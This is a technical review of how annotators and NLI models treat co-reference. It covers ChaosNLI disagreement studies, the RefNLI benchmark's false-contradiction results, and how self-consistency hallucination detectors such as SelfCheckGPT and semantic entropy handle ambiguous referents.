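Any percentage from ChaosNLI depends on how its pairs were selected. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, explain that the 1,599 MultiNLI pairs are those from one development set on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed. All five agree on most MultiNLI pairs, so ChaosNLI leaves out the easy majority. Its SNLI pairs may well be skewed toward disagreement too, since the dataset was built to study it.

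Jiang and de Marneffe examined 450 of the MultiNLI pairs and sorted the likely reasons for disagreement into ten categories. A pair could belong to more than one. They put 75 pairs, or one in six, in the co-reference category and 12 in the temporal reference category, which covers doubts about when the hypothesis is supposed to be true. The most common categories were uncertain inferences, such as whether a man who nods is agreeing, and the meanings of particular words.

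Jiang and de Marneffe found that questions of entity co-reference and event co-reference were often entangled, and they did not try to separate the two. For example, two sentences about vendors crowding the streets describe the same event only if they are about the same vendors.

In one co-reference example, the premise mentions something that Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, built for her father, "who served as Mughal Prime Minister". The hypothesis is that her husband Jahangir served as Mughal Prime Minister. The pair is a contradiction if both texts refer to the same prime minister, and neutral if the two men could have held the office at different times. Of the 100 annotators, 45 chose neutral and 31 chose contradiction.

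The other 24 chose entailment, which can't be explained by any assumption about reference. They probably saw the same names and title in both sentences and misread who held the office. Some of those who chose contradiction may have known that Jahangir was the emperor. A split vote on a reference-ambiguous pair is therefore an imperfect measure of how many people assumed co-reference.

Annotators can similarly disagree about which time a hypothesis refers to. One premise is about a park that received Corbett's name after India became independent, and the hypothesis is "The park used to be named after Corbett." The votes were 36 for entailment, 34 for neutral and 30 for contradiction. The hypothesis follows from the premise if it is about some time in the past. If it is about the present, it suggests that the park has since lost the name, which the premise doesn't support. Jiang and de Marneffe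 noted that the wording "used to" also contributed to the disagreement.

However, annotators sometimes settle on one reading without a rule. On 11 of the 75 co-reference pairs, at least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same label. Across all 75 pairs, the most popular label received 66 votes on average, almost the same as on pairs where the label depended on the meaning of a word. In the few pairs where Jiang and de Marneffe could find no reason for disagreement, the average was 84. Unclear reference therefore seems to divide annotators about as much as the other common difficulties in this set of contested pairs.

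### What annotators' explanations add

Jiang and de Marneffe had to infer the reasons for disagreement from the sentences and the votes. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) instead had 48 people label 122 MultiNLI pairs and explain every label they chose. At least ten people labelled each pair.

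Annotators could choose several labels if they were unsure, but in 83% of responses they chose only one. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people who had each settled on a single label. The researchers traced the variation in 17 of the 122 pairs to doubts about co-reference, often combined with other causes.

The labels alone can mislead. In one pair, for example, the speaker in the premise complains of getting sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." About two thirds of the responses favoured contradiction and the rest neutral.

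- One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker is sick of winter, not summer. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as assuming that both sentences refer to the same season, so that the hypothesis gets the season wrong.
- Another also chose contradiction, but reasoned that somebody who hates winter for its dead foliage probably loves summer. This annotator took the sentences to be about two different seasons and made a guess about the speaker's tastes.
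- A third chose neutral, because the same person might also complain about the summer heat.

The first two annotators agree on the label but not on what the sentences refer to. Counting votes for contradiction would therefore overestimate how many annotators assumed the season was the same. Annotators can also assume a shared referent for one part of a pair but not for another. Here, all three seem to have taken the speaker to be the same person, but they differed over what that person was complaining about.

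The first explanation is ambiguous, because an annotator who only noticed that "winter" had become "summer" might have written it without considering whether the two sentences described the same complaint. Jiang and colleagues found different reasons for the same label in 16 of the 122 pairs, though not all of these involved reference.

Jiang and colleagues also included 12 pairs on which all five original MultiNLI annotators had agreed, intending to use them to catch careless workers. The most common label matched the original on all 12, but some workers chose other labels and gave legitimate reasons for them. Five annotators can evidently agree on a label even when a minority of people would read the sentences differently, so high agreement is weaker evidence that annotators share a rule.

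In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the explanations from three datasets into eight categories, placing each explanation in the most prominent one. The datasets were the 122 pairs above, a set of 500 MultiNLI pairs called VariErr, and e-SNLI, which adds explanations to SNLI. Co-reference was less frequent than the other categories in all three datasets.

The finding is better evidence of what people find worth explaining than of how often annotators rely on co-reference. Annotators may rely on it without saying so, because people seldom mention an assumption they make automatically. An annotator who labels the boombox pair a contradiction is likely to write that a woman is not a man, and to leave out the assumption that both texts describe the same person. Even if the annotator mentioned that assumption in passing, it would go unrecorded, because each explanation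 gets only one category.

A more useful category here is "absence of mention", where the annotator points out that the premise doesn't mention something in the hypothesis. Hong and colleagues found that such explanations usually accompany the label neutral, but in one of their examples two annotators used this reasoning and one of them chose contradiction. As with the sumo wrestlers, some people treat whatever the premise leaves out as unknown, and others treat it as absent.

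Agreement on labels sometimes predicted little about agreement on reasons. Hong and colleagues compared four annotators who had labelled nearly all of the 122 pairs. The annotators' explanations matched in category at a rate of 0.62 when all four chose the same label and 0.60 when they split two against two. In VariErr, the corresponding rates were 0.76 and 0.56, so agreement on labels was a better predictor there.

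Annotators also differ in how readily they choose neutral. Four people labelled all of VariErr, and the share of neutral labels ranged from 44% for one annotator to nearly 60% for another. They judged the same pairs, so the difference must come from the annotators. Where reference is in doubt, a dataset's labels may depend partly on how many of its annotators tend to choose neutral.

### How much disagreement comes from reference

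Chen and colleagues checked 500 random pairs from each of ChaosNLI's two parts, SNLI and MultiNLI, to estimate how much of the annotators' disagreement comes from ambiguous reference. They judged reference to be ambiguous in about 46% of the MultiNLI pairs, close to the 47% given earlier for SNLI.

The MultiNLI figure is nearly three times as high as the one in six that Jiang and de Marneffe found in the same collection, but the two teams counted different things. Jiang and de Marneffe recorded co-reference when they thought it could explain a disagreement. Chen and colleagues applied the strict rules they had written for RefNLI, their fact-checking benchmark. One example in their instructions, printed in an appendix, pairs a claim about coal in Wales with a sentence about the coal port of Newcastle. The reference counts as ambiguous because Wales also has a small town called Newcastle, although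 the sentence describes the world's largest coal-exporting harbour. This caution suits fact-checking, but few ordinary readers would share it. Neither figure applies to SNLI or MultiNLI as a whole, because of how ChaosNLI's pairs were chosen.

Chen and colleagues also found that the majority label was more often neutral on ambiguous pairs, and more often entailment or contradiction on the others. We would expect this if annotators given no rule hesitate to assume co-reference. But a hypothesis that introduces new details tends to be neutral anyway, and it may also be harder to connect with the premise, so the ambiguity may not have caused the neutral labels.

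#### A conflict between the text and the numbers

Chen and colleagues tested whether ambiguity increases disagreement by correlating, across pairs, the number of votes for one label with the number for another. They interpreted a correlation of −1 as perfect agreement about how to distinguish the two labels, and higher values as more confusion between them.

| Pairs | Entailment and neutral | Entailment and contradiction | Contradiction and neutral |
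|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, unambiguous | −0.74 | −0.48 | −0.23 |
| SNLI, ambiguous | −0.36 | −0.51 | −0.61 |
| MultiNLI, unambiguous | −0.64 | −0.74 | −0.03 |
| MultiNLI, ambiguous | −0.52 | −0.70 | −0.25 |

The paper states that annotators agree better about contradiction and neutral when reference is unambiguous, and worse about entailment and neutral. By the paper's own interpretation, the numbers show the opposite in both datasets. For contradiction and neutral in SNLI, the correlation is −0.61 on ambiguous pairs and −0.23 on unambiguous ones. The text and numbers are the same in the preprint and the published version.

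All four comparisons are reversed between the table and the text. The table's "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" labels may be swapped, or the text may misread a correct table; the paper does not give enough information to tell. The conflict matters less than it seems, because these correlations are a poor measure of agreement whichever version is right.

#### Why the correlations do not measure agreement

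Let E, N and C be the numbers of votes for entailment, neutral and contradiction on a pair. They always add up to 100, so C + N = 100 − E, and C + N must vary across pairs exactly as much as E does. In terms of variances and the covariance,

Var(C) + Var(N) + 2 Cov(C, N) = Var(E).

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

r(C, N) = (Var(E) − Var(C) − Var(N)) / (2 × sd(C) × sd(N)).

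The correlation between contradiction and neutral therefore depends only on how much the votes for each label vary from pair to pair. Two small examples show that it does not depend directly on whether annotators agree on any particular pair.

- Suppose annotators are unanimous on three pairs, one of each label. There is no disagreement at all, but the correlation between contradiction and neutral is −0.5.
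- Suppose nobody chooses entailment on two pairs. On one, the vote is 55 to 45 for contradiction, and on the other it is 55 to 45 for neutral. Annotators are almost evenly divided on both, but the correlation is −1, which Chen and colleagues would interpret as perfect agreement.

The mix of labels can also shift the correlation between contradiction and neutral votes. If a set of pairs contains more clear entailments, the variance of the entailment votes, Var(E), rises and the correlation moves towards zero or above it. Chen and colleagues report that majorities for entailment and contradiction are more common among the unambiguous pairs. This alone could have weakened the correlation for those pairs, even if annotators were just as good at telling contradiction from neutral.

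A more direct measure would be the chance that, of two annotators picked at random from the 100, one chose contradiction and the other neutral. If C annotators chose contradiction and N chose neutral, this chance is 2CN / (100 × 99). It is zero for each of the three unanimous pairs, 50% for each of the two divided ones and 28% for the pair about Jahangir. Comparing its average on ambiguous and unambiguous pairs would show whether annotators disagree between these two labels more often in one group than in the other. Chen and colleagues did not report this, so their re-analysis leaves open whether ambiguous reference makes people disagree more about contradiction.

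## How models trained on these labels treat unrelated texts

Training adjusts an NLI model to assign a higher probability to the label that annotators chose for each pair, but the model doesn't receive the instructions they followed. If nearly every hypothesis in the training data describes the same scene as its premise, the model can do well without checking whether the two texts refer to the same thing.

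If two texts can contradict each other only when they share a referent, the probability of a contradiction is *p* × *c*, where *p* is the probability that they share a referent and *c* is the probability that they conflict if they do. In data written about shared scenes, *p* is close to 1, so a model that estimates only *c* makes few mistakes. But if a search engine supplies the premises, *p* might be 0.05. With *c* at 0.9, the probability of a contradiction is then 0.045, while the model still outputs 0.9.

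Some contradictions in SNLI pair captions of unrelated scenes, so a model trained on it can learn to treat a change of subject as a sign of contradiction. Such a model would label unrelated texts as contradictory even when their claims don't conflict.

Chen and colleagues looked for these errors in fact-checking by comparing FEVER claims with Wikipedia sentences. They used an NLI model that Nie and colleagues had built by training RoBERTa, an earlier language model, on several NLI datasets. Sentences from pages other than the claim's own were mostly about something else, so the model should have labelled nearly all of them neutral, but it predicted contradiction much more often than entailment for both true and false claims.

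The result for true claims matters because NLI models can also predict contradictions without comparing the texts. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that a classifier shown only the hypothesis gets 54.3% of MultiNLI labels right, where guessing would get about a third. Contradictory hypotheses often contain words such as "not" or "never", so a model might label a claim as contradicted because it is worded like a false one. This probably explains some of the false contradictions, but it doesn't easily explain why models predict them for true claims too.

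### The RefNLI benchmark

Chen and colleagues then built RefNLI to examine the errors more closely.

1. They took claims from the validation and test sets of FEVER and VitaminC.
2. For each claim, they retrieved ten passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with BM25, a search method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query.
3. They ran the RoBERTa model on the claim and each sentence in the passages.
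4. They kept the pairs for which the model predicted entailment or contradiction and the sentence came from a page other than the claim's own, and drew a random sample of these.
5. One of the researchers labelled each sampled pair and another checked the label.

RefNLI has 1,143 pairs of claims and evidence: 905 neutral, 135 ambiguous, 66 contradictions and 37 entailments. Annotators had to imagine that a language model had produced the claim, and decide whether the evidence would justify telling a user that the claim was true, that it was false, or neither.

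- **Entailment:** the texts probably concern the same thing, and the evidence fully supports the claim. The claim "Same Old Love is a work of music" gets this label beside a sentence listing the television shows on which somebody performed "Same Old Love".
- **Contradiction:** the texts probably concern the same thing, and the claim is unlikely to be true given the evidence. One claim is that *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* is "exclusively a Japanese television series", and the evidence mentions comic books based on the series.
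- **Ambiguous:** the label depends on what the texts refer to, and they don't settle it. The claim is that Sabbir Khan first directed a film in 2001, and the evidence is that "he" made his directorial debut in 2009. The texts conflict if "he" is Khan, since a director has only one debut.
- **Neutral:** the evidence can't support or contradict the claim, whatever its expressions refer to. The earlier pair about coal in Wales gets this label because coal is not a rare-earth element, so the evidence would be irrelevant even if it concerned Wales.

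The *Buffy* label depends on taking "exclusively" to mean that *Buffy* is only a television series. If the word means that the series is exclusively Japanese, the comics are irrelevant.

Three of the researchers separately labelled 102 of the claims, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.83. This agreement is high for four labels, but annotators could skip truly unclear pairs, so the benchmark probably leaves out some of the pairs they would have disagreed about most.

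RefNLI also keeps part of the co-reference assumption. If the evidence gives a time and the claim doesn't, annotators assume somebody made the claim right after the event. In an example from the instructions, the claim is that *The Predator* made more than $97 million, and the evidence gives its earnings as over $172 million by March 2011. The label is entailment, although the evidence mentions that the film belongs to a franchise, and a reader might wonder whether both sentences refer to the same film.

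#### What the scores measure

The percentages that Chen and colleagues report for each model imply 1,008 predictions, the number of pairs left after removing the 135 ambiguous ones. The scores therefore exclude the pairs whose label depends on whether the texts share a referent.

The neutral pairs can be neutral for two reasons. In some pairs, the texts are clearly about different things, so a model that ignores reference may see a conflict between them. Other pairs, like the coal pair, are neutral even if we assume that both texts describe the same place, so a model could make the co-reference assumption and still label them correctly. Chen and colleagues don't report how many pairs are of each kind. So when a model wrongly labels a RefNLI pair as a contradiction, we can't always attribute the error to a mistake about reference.

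### How the models did

Chen and colleagues trained the language model T5-large on SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI, VitaminC and a version of FEVER, separately and in combination. For comparison, they prompted Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a much larger model from Google, with eight labelled examples. The table shows the published percentages and the whole-number counts they imply. The last column gives the share of neutral pairs that each model labelled neutral.

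| Training data or model | True contradictions | False contradictions | Precision | Recall | Neutral recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 62 | 676 | 8.40% | 93.94% | 21.99% |
| MultiNLI | 62 | 506 | 10.91% | 93.94% | 42.21% |
| ANLI | 60 | 255 | 19.04% | 90.91% | 66.96% |
| VitaminC | 55 | 225 | 19.64% | 83.33% | 67.40% |
| FEVER | 9 | 134 | 6.29% | 13.64% | 66.74% |
| All five | 61 | 326 | 15.76% | 92.42% | 53.92% |
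| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 39 | 67 | 36.79% | 59.09% | 90.49% |

T5-large trained on all five datasets found 61 of the 66 contradictions but also reported 326 false ones. It labelled about 36% of the neutral pairs as contradictions and about 10% as entailments.

The model trained on SNLI alone labelled roughly three quarters of the neutral pairs as contradictions. Its precision on contradictions was 8.40%, barely better than the 6.5% it would have achieved by labelling every scored pair a contradiction. It produced 676 false contradictions but only 32 false entailments. We would expect this imbalance if the model had learned from SNLI that unrelated texts conflict. However, an unrelated sentence is also more likely to differ from a claim than to appear to support it, so the model might have produced more false contradictions than false entailments even without learning this.

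The model trained on FEVER was poor in a different way. It found only nine contradictions. It labelled 67% of the neutral pairs neutral, but it gave that label to 66% of all the scored pairs, so its neutral labels were almost unrelated to whether a pair was neutral. Training on fact-checking data evidently doesn't solve the problem by itself, although training on VitaminC worked much better.

#### Whether ANLI helps

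Chen and colleagues concluded that ANLI was the most useful of the five datasets for detecting contradictions. They did not attribute this to its looser approach to co-reference, since the datasets differ in many other ways.

One measure in the comparison was AUROC. For contradiction, this is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen contradiction a higher contradiction score than a randomly chosen pair with another label. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The model trained on ANLI scored 92.18%, higher than the models trained on any other single dataset and slightly higher than the model trained on all five datasets together (90.91%).

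Chen and colleagues also state that leaving out one dataset at a time showed ANLI to be the most useful, but their figures don't support this. Leaving out ANLI raised precision on contradictions from 15.76% to 19.87%. It lowered the AUROC to 88.50%, but leaving out FEVER or VitaminC lowered the AUROC slightly more.

#### The claim of over 80% false contradictions

According to the paper's abstract, both the trained models and prompted language models make "> 80% false contradiction" predictions. The figure is the share of a model's reported contradictions that are false. For the model trained on all five datasets, that share is 84%, although the model calls about 36% of unrelated pairs contradictory.

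The abstract's figure also doesn't apply to Gemini. About 63% of the contradictions it reported were false, and it labelled only about 7% of the neutral pairs a contradiction. But it missed 27 of the 66 real contradictions, so the low rate on neutral pairs may partly reflect a higher threshold for using the label rather than a better ability to distinguish contradictions from neutral pairs. An AUROC could help to separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues couldn't calculate one without access to Gemini's probabilities.

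### Why these rates do not apply to ordinary text

Because of how Chen and colleagues selected the pairs, the RoBERTa model had misclassified all 905 neutral ones. T5-large learned from similar data, so it would probably repeat many of those mistakes. Its rate of false contradictions should be lower on retrieved sentences that were not selected this way.

The selection probably also inflates recall, because RefNLI excludes any contradiction that the RoBERTa model labelled neutral. It favours Gemini in the comparison too, because Gemini didn't learn the task from the same datasets and so was less likely to repeat the RoBERTa model's errors.

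As with AuContraire, precision also depends on how common contradictions are, and they make up only 6.5% of RefNLI's scored pairs. In a collection with equal numbers of contradictions and neutral pairs, a model that found 92% of the contradictions and labelled 36% of the neutral pairs as contradictions would have a precision of about 72%.

Contradictions may be harder to learn than the other labels even when reference is not in doubt. Chen and colleagues trained six models of different sizes on MultiNLI, and all six did worst on contradictions when tested on new MultiNLI pairs. The largest model's F-score was about 88% for contradictions, 92% for neutral pairs and 94% for entailments. These differences are too small to explain much of the result on RefNLI.

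### Removing training pairs with few shared words

If the training labels caused the false contradictions, removing the labels that depend on the co-reference assumption should make such errors less frequent. Chen and colleagues could not practically check hundreds of thousands of pairs by hand, so they used word overlap as a rough guide. They measured it with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. They dropped every entailment and contradiction pair with a similarity of 0.15 or less, and resampled the neutral pairs to keep the labels balanced.

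The sentences about the race car and the lonely road share only the word "a" out of 17 different words, so their similarity is about 0.06 and the filter removes the pair. The two boat sentences share six of their eight different words, so their similarity is 0.75 and a filter of this kind would keep them. It mainly removes pairs about different subjects and tends to keep pairs that are worded alike, which may describe different events.

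The filter can also remove labels that need no assumption about reference. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" whichever dogs the writer had in mind. The sentences share only the word "are", so their similarity is 0.1 if only words are counted.

After filtering, the precision of the model trained on the five datasets rose from 15.76% to 20.29% on contradictions, and its recall fell from 92.42% to 84.85%. The model wrongly labelled 106 fewer pairs as contradictions but missed five more real ones. Its AUROC rose only from 90.91% to 91.18%, so it was hardly better at ranking contradictions above other pairs. Most of the improvement in precision could have come from predicting contradiction less often.

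Filtering also did no better than leaving out MultiNLI altogether, which gave a precision of 22.30% and a recall of 90.91%, though a lower AUROC (89.62%). Chen and colleagues didn't compare the filter with removing the same number of pairs at random. The experiment is therefore consistent with their explanation but is weak evidence that the co-reference assumption caused the errors.

#### An error in the published results

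For the filtering experiment, both the preprint and the published version mistakenly list the unfiltered model's contradiction scores (15.76% precision and 90.91% AUROC) as its entailment scores. The main results give its entailment scores as 25.78% and 94.53%. The filter therefore raised entailment precision by about 6.5 percentage points, to 32.26%, rather than by the 16.5 points implied by the mistaken figures, and hardly changed the AUROC.

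The recall for entailment after filtering also seems to be wrong. The paper gives 84.85%, the same as for contradiction, but with 37 entailments, no whole number of correct answers produces that percentage. The other figures imply that the model found 30 of the 37, or 81.08%.

#### Training on missing evidence

Another approach is to add training pairs that a model should decline to judge. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes a similar problem in fact-checkers trained only on claims paired with the evidence needed to judge them. This training does not penalise a model for giving the same verdict when the evidence is missing. The paper proposes also training the model on claims whose evidence has been removed, and penalising it for keeping its original verdict. The equivalent for co-reference would be to replace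 a premise with a similar one about a different person or event, and train the model to label the new pair neutral.

### Tests of newer models

T5-large and Gemini 1.0 Ultra are now old models, and published RefNLI results for newer ones are hard to find. The more recent studies below test related abilities on material other than RefNLI, so their figures can't show how much models have improved since Chen and colleagues' experiments.

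#### Entities with the same name

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on finding Wikipedia facts that contradict another Wikipedia passage. They built three kinds of system around these models and found that all of them "frequently conflate distinct entities that share the same name", but gave no count of these errors. Their own system, CLAIRE, also compared facts from different periods as though the facts described the same time.

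CLAIRE can look up extra information to tell similarly named entities apart, so a lack of context does not fully explain the errors. When Semnani and colleagues ran it on 700 random Wikipedia facts, it flagged 44 as possibly inconsistent, and human reviewers confirmed 23. The other 21 may not all involve reference, since CLAIRE also made mistakes about rounding, translation and differences of opinion.

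Another of their systems prompted GPT-4o to compare a fact with each retrieved passage separately, and counted the fact as inconsistent if any passage appeared to refute it. Under this rule, even a low error rate per passage can produce many false reports. If a model wrongly reports a contradiction for 2% of unrelated passages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report among 20 passages is about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). The system classified 67% of the facts in the test set correctly, compared with 59% for calling every fact consistent.

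Language models can often distinguish entities internally when they have enough context. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) measured how well models' numerical representations of names separated different entities with the same name. The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. In Llama 2 7B, the representations of the country Georgia and the US state of Georgia were mixed together at the start of processing but clearly separated by the eighth layer. So when a model wrongly labels texts about two people with the same name as contradictory, this doesn't prove that it can't tell them apart. The text may give too little context, or the model may not use the distinction when it chooses a label.

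#### Different entities within one document

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find contradictions within ten privacy policies. They judged only 18 of the 120 reported contradictions to be real. They counted borderline cases as false, so the models might have done somewhat better under a more lenient standard.

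One of the false reports concerned WhatsApp's policy, which names WhatsApp Ireland as the service provider for users in the European Union in one sentence and directs privacy questions to WhatsApp LLC in the United States in another. These are different companies with different roles, so the sentences don't conflict. A model reported a contradiction when the prompt did not define "contradiction", but not when it gave a precise definition.

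The detailed prompt raised precision from 9.1% to 26.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 17.1% to 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Aryal and colleagues attribute the improvement to the definition. About three quarters of the contradictions reported with the detailed prompt were still false, and Aryal and colleagues don't state how many of those resulted from confusing one entity with another.

#### Evidence that does not address the claim

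A model can also treat a text that doesn't mention a claim as contradicting it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedic claims produced by a language model, gives its automated judge a strict rule to prevent this. The judge may call a claim refuted only if the evidence states something incompatible with it, and must answer "insufficient" if the evidence doesn't mention the subject. According to *LLMpedia*, a judge without this rule confuses the two cases and overcounts false claims.

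Fact-checking systems also still struggle to recognise insufficient evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that in the second AVeriTeC competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with too little evidence or conflicting evidence. The combined figure doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from irrelevant evidence, or how often systems mistook such evidence for a contradiction.

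Models have trouble with neutral pairs even when both texts concern the same subject. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested language models on sentence pairs about category theory. Llama 3 labelled more than 90% of the contradictions and entailments correctly but only 48% of the neutral pairs, and it labelled 35% of the neutral pairs as contradictions. Claude 3 labelled about 85% of the neutral pairs correctly. Errors on unrelated texts may therefore partly reflect a wider difficulty with the neutral label.

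Errors on unrelated text sometimes come from the program around a model. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) compared an NLI model with prompted language models on scientific claims. The NLI model's average F-score across the three labels was 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, a small language model, reached 0.79. But the study's method for combining the NLI model's predictions ignored the neutral probabilities. If the model gave every retrieved sentence a 97% chance of being neutral, 2% of contradicting the claim and 1% of supporting it, the method would compare only the last two figures and give contradiction a score of two thirds, which is enough for the verdict "Contradict". About half the claims had too little evidence to judge, so the low score is weak evidence of whether the NLI model itself could recognise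 irrelevant text.

#### Questions with several possible referents

Question answering poses a related problem, because documents that give different answers may concern different entities. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad et al., 2025) introduces a test in which a model must keep the answers for different entities while discarding misinformation and irrelevant documents. The best existing system tested, which used Llama 3.3 70B, gave exactly the expected answers only 32.6% of the time. Ambiguous names are only one part of this test, so the score doesn't isolate their effect.

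*It Depends* tested models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 on questions whose referent was unclear. The models usually chose one referent or covered all the possibilities, instead of expressing doubt or asking what the user meant. They handled unclear referents worse when users asked for simple language. Further training on examples of preferred answers substantially improved Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the study. If a model that checks for contradictions also settles on one referent without saying so, readers can't tell from its label whether it considered the alternative.

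## False and inconsistent contradictions when model answers are compared

A program can look for errors in a language model's answers by comparing the answers with each other. If two claims cannot both be true, at least one is false, so a contradiction reveals an error even if the program cannot determine which claim is false. This reasoning works only if the claims refer to the same thing. These programs work in roughly five steps, and each step can lose the information about what a claim refers to.

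1. **Collect the answers.** The program puts one question to a model several times, or gathers answers that a model gave to different users. The question fixes the referent, as in "When was Erik Holm born?", but not if two people have that name.
2. **Split them into claims.** "Holm trained in Oslo, and he moved to Malmö in 1950" becomes two claims. The second begins with "he", and the name that explains it is now in the other claim.
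3. **Pair the claims.** The program matches each claim with a claim or a whole answer from another sample. If it matches them by wording, two claims about moving to Malmö become a pair even if they concern different people.
4. **Label each pair.** An NLI model or a prompted language model receives the two texts and whatever else the program passes on. If the program drops the question, the answer "In 1921" has no subject at all.
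5. **Turn the labels into a score.** The program might use the score to warn a reader, edit the answer or penalise the model in training. A score of 0.4 doesn't show whether the answers disagreed about one person or described two.

A question can leave unclear who or what it refers to even if it contains no ambiguous name. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) also lists roles that several people have held, missing details ("Who won the world cup?" gives neither sport nor year), and answers that change over time. Changes over time are a particular problem when model answers are collected over several months, because an agency, for example, may have changed its head in between.

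Splitting a sentence into separate facts can lose the referent even when the original sentence is clear. *Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) divides a sentence about a girl on a swing into facts that include "A girl is swinging" and "The girl is rather high". Without the first fact, a checker can't tell which girl the second is about. Partial names cause a similar problem. One example of uncertain verification in the annotation guide of *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) is a claim that uses a person's full name when the document doesn't.

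### How published methods fix the referent

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about a named subject, then sampled 20 more passages from the same prompt to compare with it.

In the NLI version, which checks each sentence of the main passage against every other passage, the NLI model produces a raw score *z* for each of its three labels, but SelfCheckGPT uses only the scores for entailment and contradiction:

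P(contradiction) = exp(*z*_c) / (exp(*z*_e) + exp(*z*_c)).

This leaves out the neutral label, which is correct for most pairs with different referents. A pair that is almost certainly neutral can therefore receive a high contradiction score, as it can with the method Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues used to combine predictions.

Another version uses a language model to check whether each sampled passage supports the sentence, and counts the answer "No" as a sign of inconsistency. The answer is "No" both when a passage contradicts the sentence's claim and when it doesn't mention that claim.

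Ignoring the difference does less harm here than in a contradiction dataset, because Manakul and colleagues wanted to find invented sentences, and a sentence that no other sample supports is suspicious anyway. The area under the precision-recall curve for finding inaccurate sentences was 92.5% for the NLI version and 93.4% for the prompted one, compared with 73.0% for guessing. But they didn't choose subjects whose names belong to several people, so we can learn little about ambiguous names from these results.

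They do mention such a name when they explain why uncertainty should indicate error. A model can confidently continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer", but it will be uncertain how to continue "John Smith is a", and they expect that uncertainty to lead to a false statement. The model could also be uncertain because there are many John Smiths, so several of the possible continuations are true of somebody.

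#### Joining the question to the answer

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) included the question when comparing a model's answers. Their measure, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning, placing two answers in the same group only if an NLI model finds that each entails the other. It then calculates how evenly the probability is spread over the groups. If every answer means the same thing, the entropy is zero.

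Kuhn and colleagues join the question to each answer before this test, because "Paris" on its own does not entail "The capital of France is Paris". They checked 300 of the NLI model's judgments by hand and found it accurate on 92.7% of answers to one set of questions and 95.5% of those to another.

Adding the question to each answer supplies a missing subject, but it doesn't show which person an ambiguous name refers to. "When was Erik Holm born? 1921" and "When was Erik Holm born? 1984" could be about different men, but the repeated name probably makes an NLI model more likely to treat them as describing the same one. Labelling the pair neutral instead of contradictory wouldn't lower the entropy, because any two answers that don't entail each other go into separate groups.

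For longer answers such as biographies, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, considered regenerating each sentence from the text before it, but found that the new sentence often covered a different aspect of the person's life, such as family instead of profession. They therefore split each biography into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim might answer. The original model answered each question three more times, and they scored the claim by averaging the entropy over its questions.

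The rewritten question now has to specify who or what the claim refers to. If the claim is "He moved to Malmö in 1950", the question must specify who "he" is, and perhaps which move the claim describes.

Semantic entropy can also produce false alarms when the referent is clear, so resolving every problem of reference would not eliminate them. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The method put these answers in different groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this error to overly sensitive grouping.

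#### Fixing the subject and relation first

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) stated the assumption explicitly in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*. They required contradictory sentences to describe the same subject and designed the second sentence to meet this requirement.

1. A model writes a description of something, such as the computer scientist William T. Freeman.
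2. A program extracts a subject, a relation and a value from one sentence. From a sentence about Freeman's birth, the subject is "He" and the relation is "was born".
3. The program removes the value and asks the model for a new sentence that fills the gap. It also supplies Freeman's name and the preceding text, which describes him as an artificial intelligence researcher.
4. A language model receives the name, the preceding text and both sentences, and decides whether the sentences contradict each other.

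In this example, the original sentence put Freeman's birth in 1955 and the new one put it in 1960. He was born in 1957, so both were wrong.

Mündler and colleagues also tried less and more restrictive ways of obtaining the second sentence. This is the closest thing to a published measurement of the harm mismatched referents cause.

| Instruction for the second sentence | Sentences with a contradiction | Precision of the detector |
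|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 5.1% | 76.8% |
| Rephrase the first sentence | 0.2% | 33.3% |
| Write questions about the first sentence and answer them | 10.3% | 81.9% |
| Fill the gap after the subject and relation | 17.7% | 84.2% |

According to Mündler and colleagues, a model that simply continued the text often produced a sentence about a different subject. In this experiment, that made the detector less precise, but mainly it left fewer contradictions to find. If the detector had found 83.2% of the real contradictions under every instruction, as it did under the gap-filling one, it would have reported roughly three false contradictions per 100 sentences with gap-filling and only about one with continuation.

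Even when the subject and relation are fixed, different values don't always conflict, so the method still needs a detector that can tell functional relations (those that allow only one value per subject) from others.

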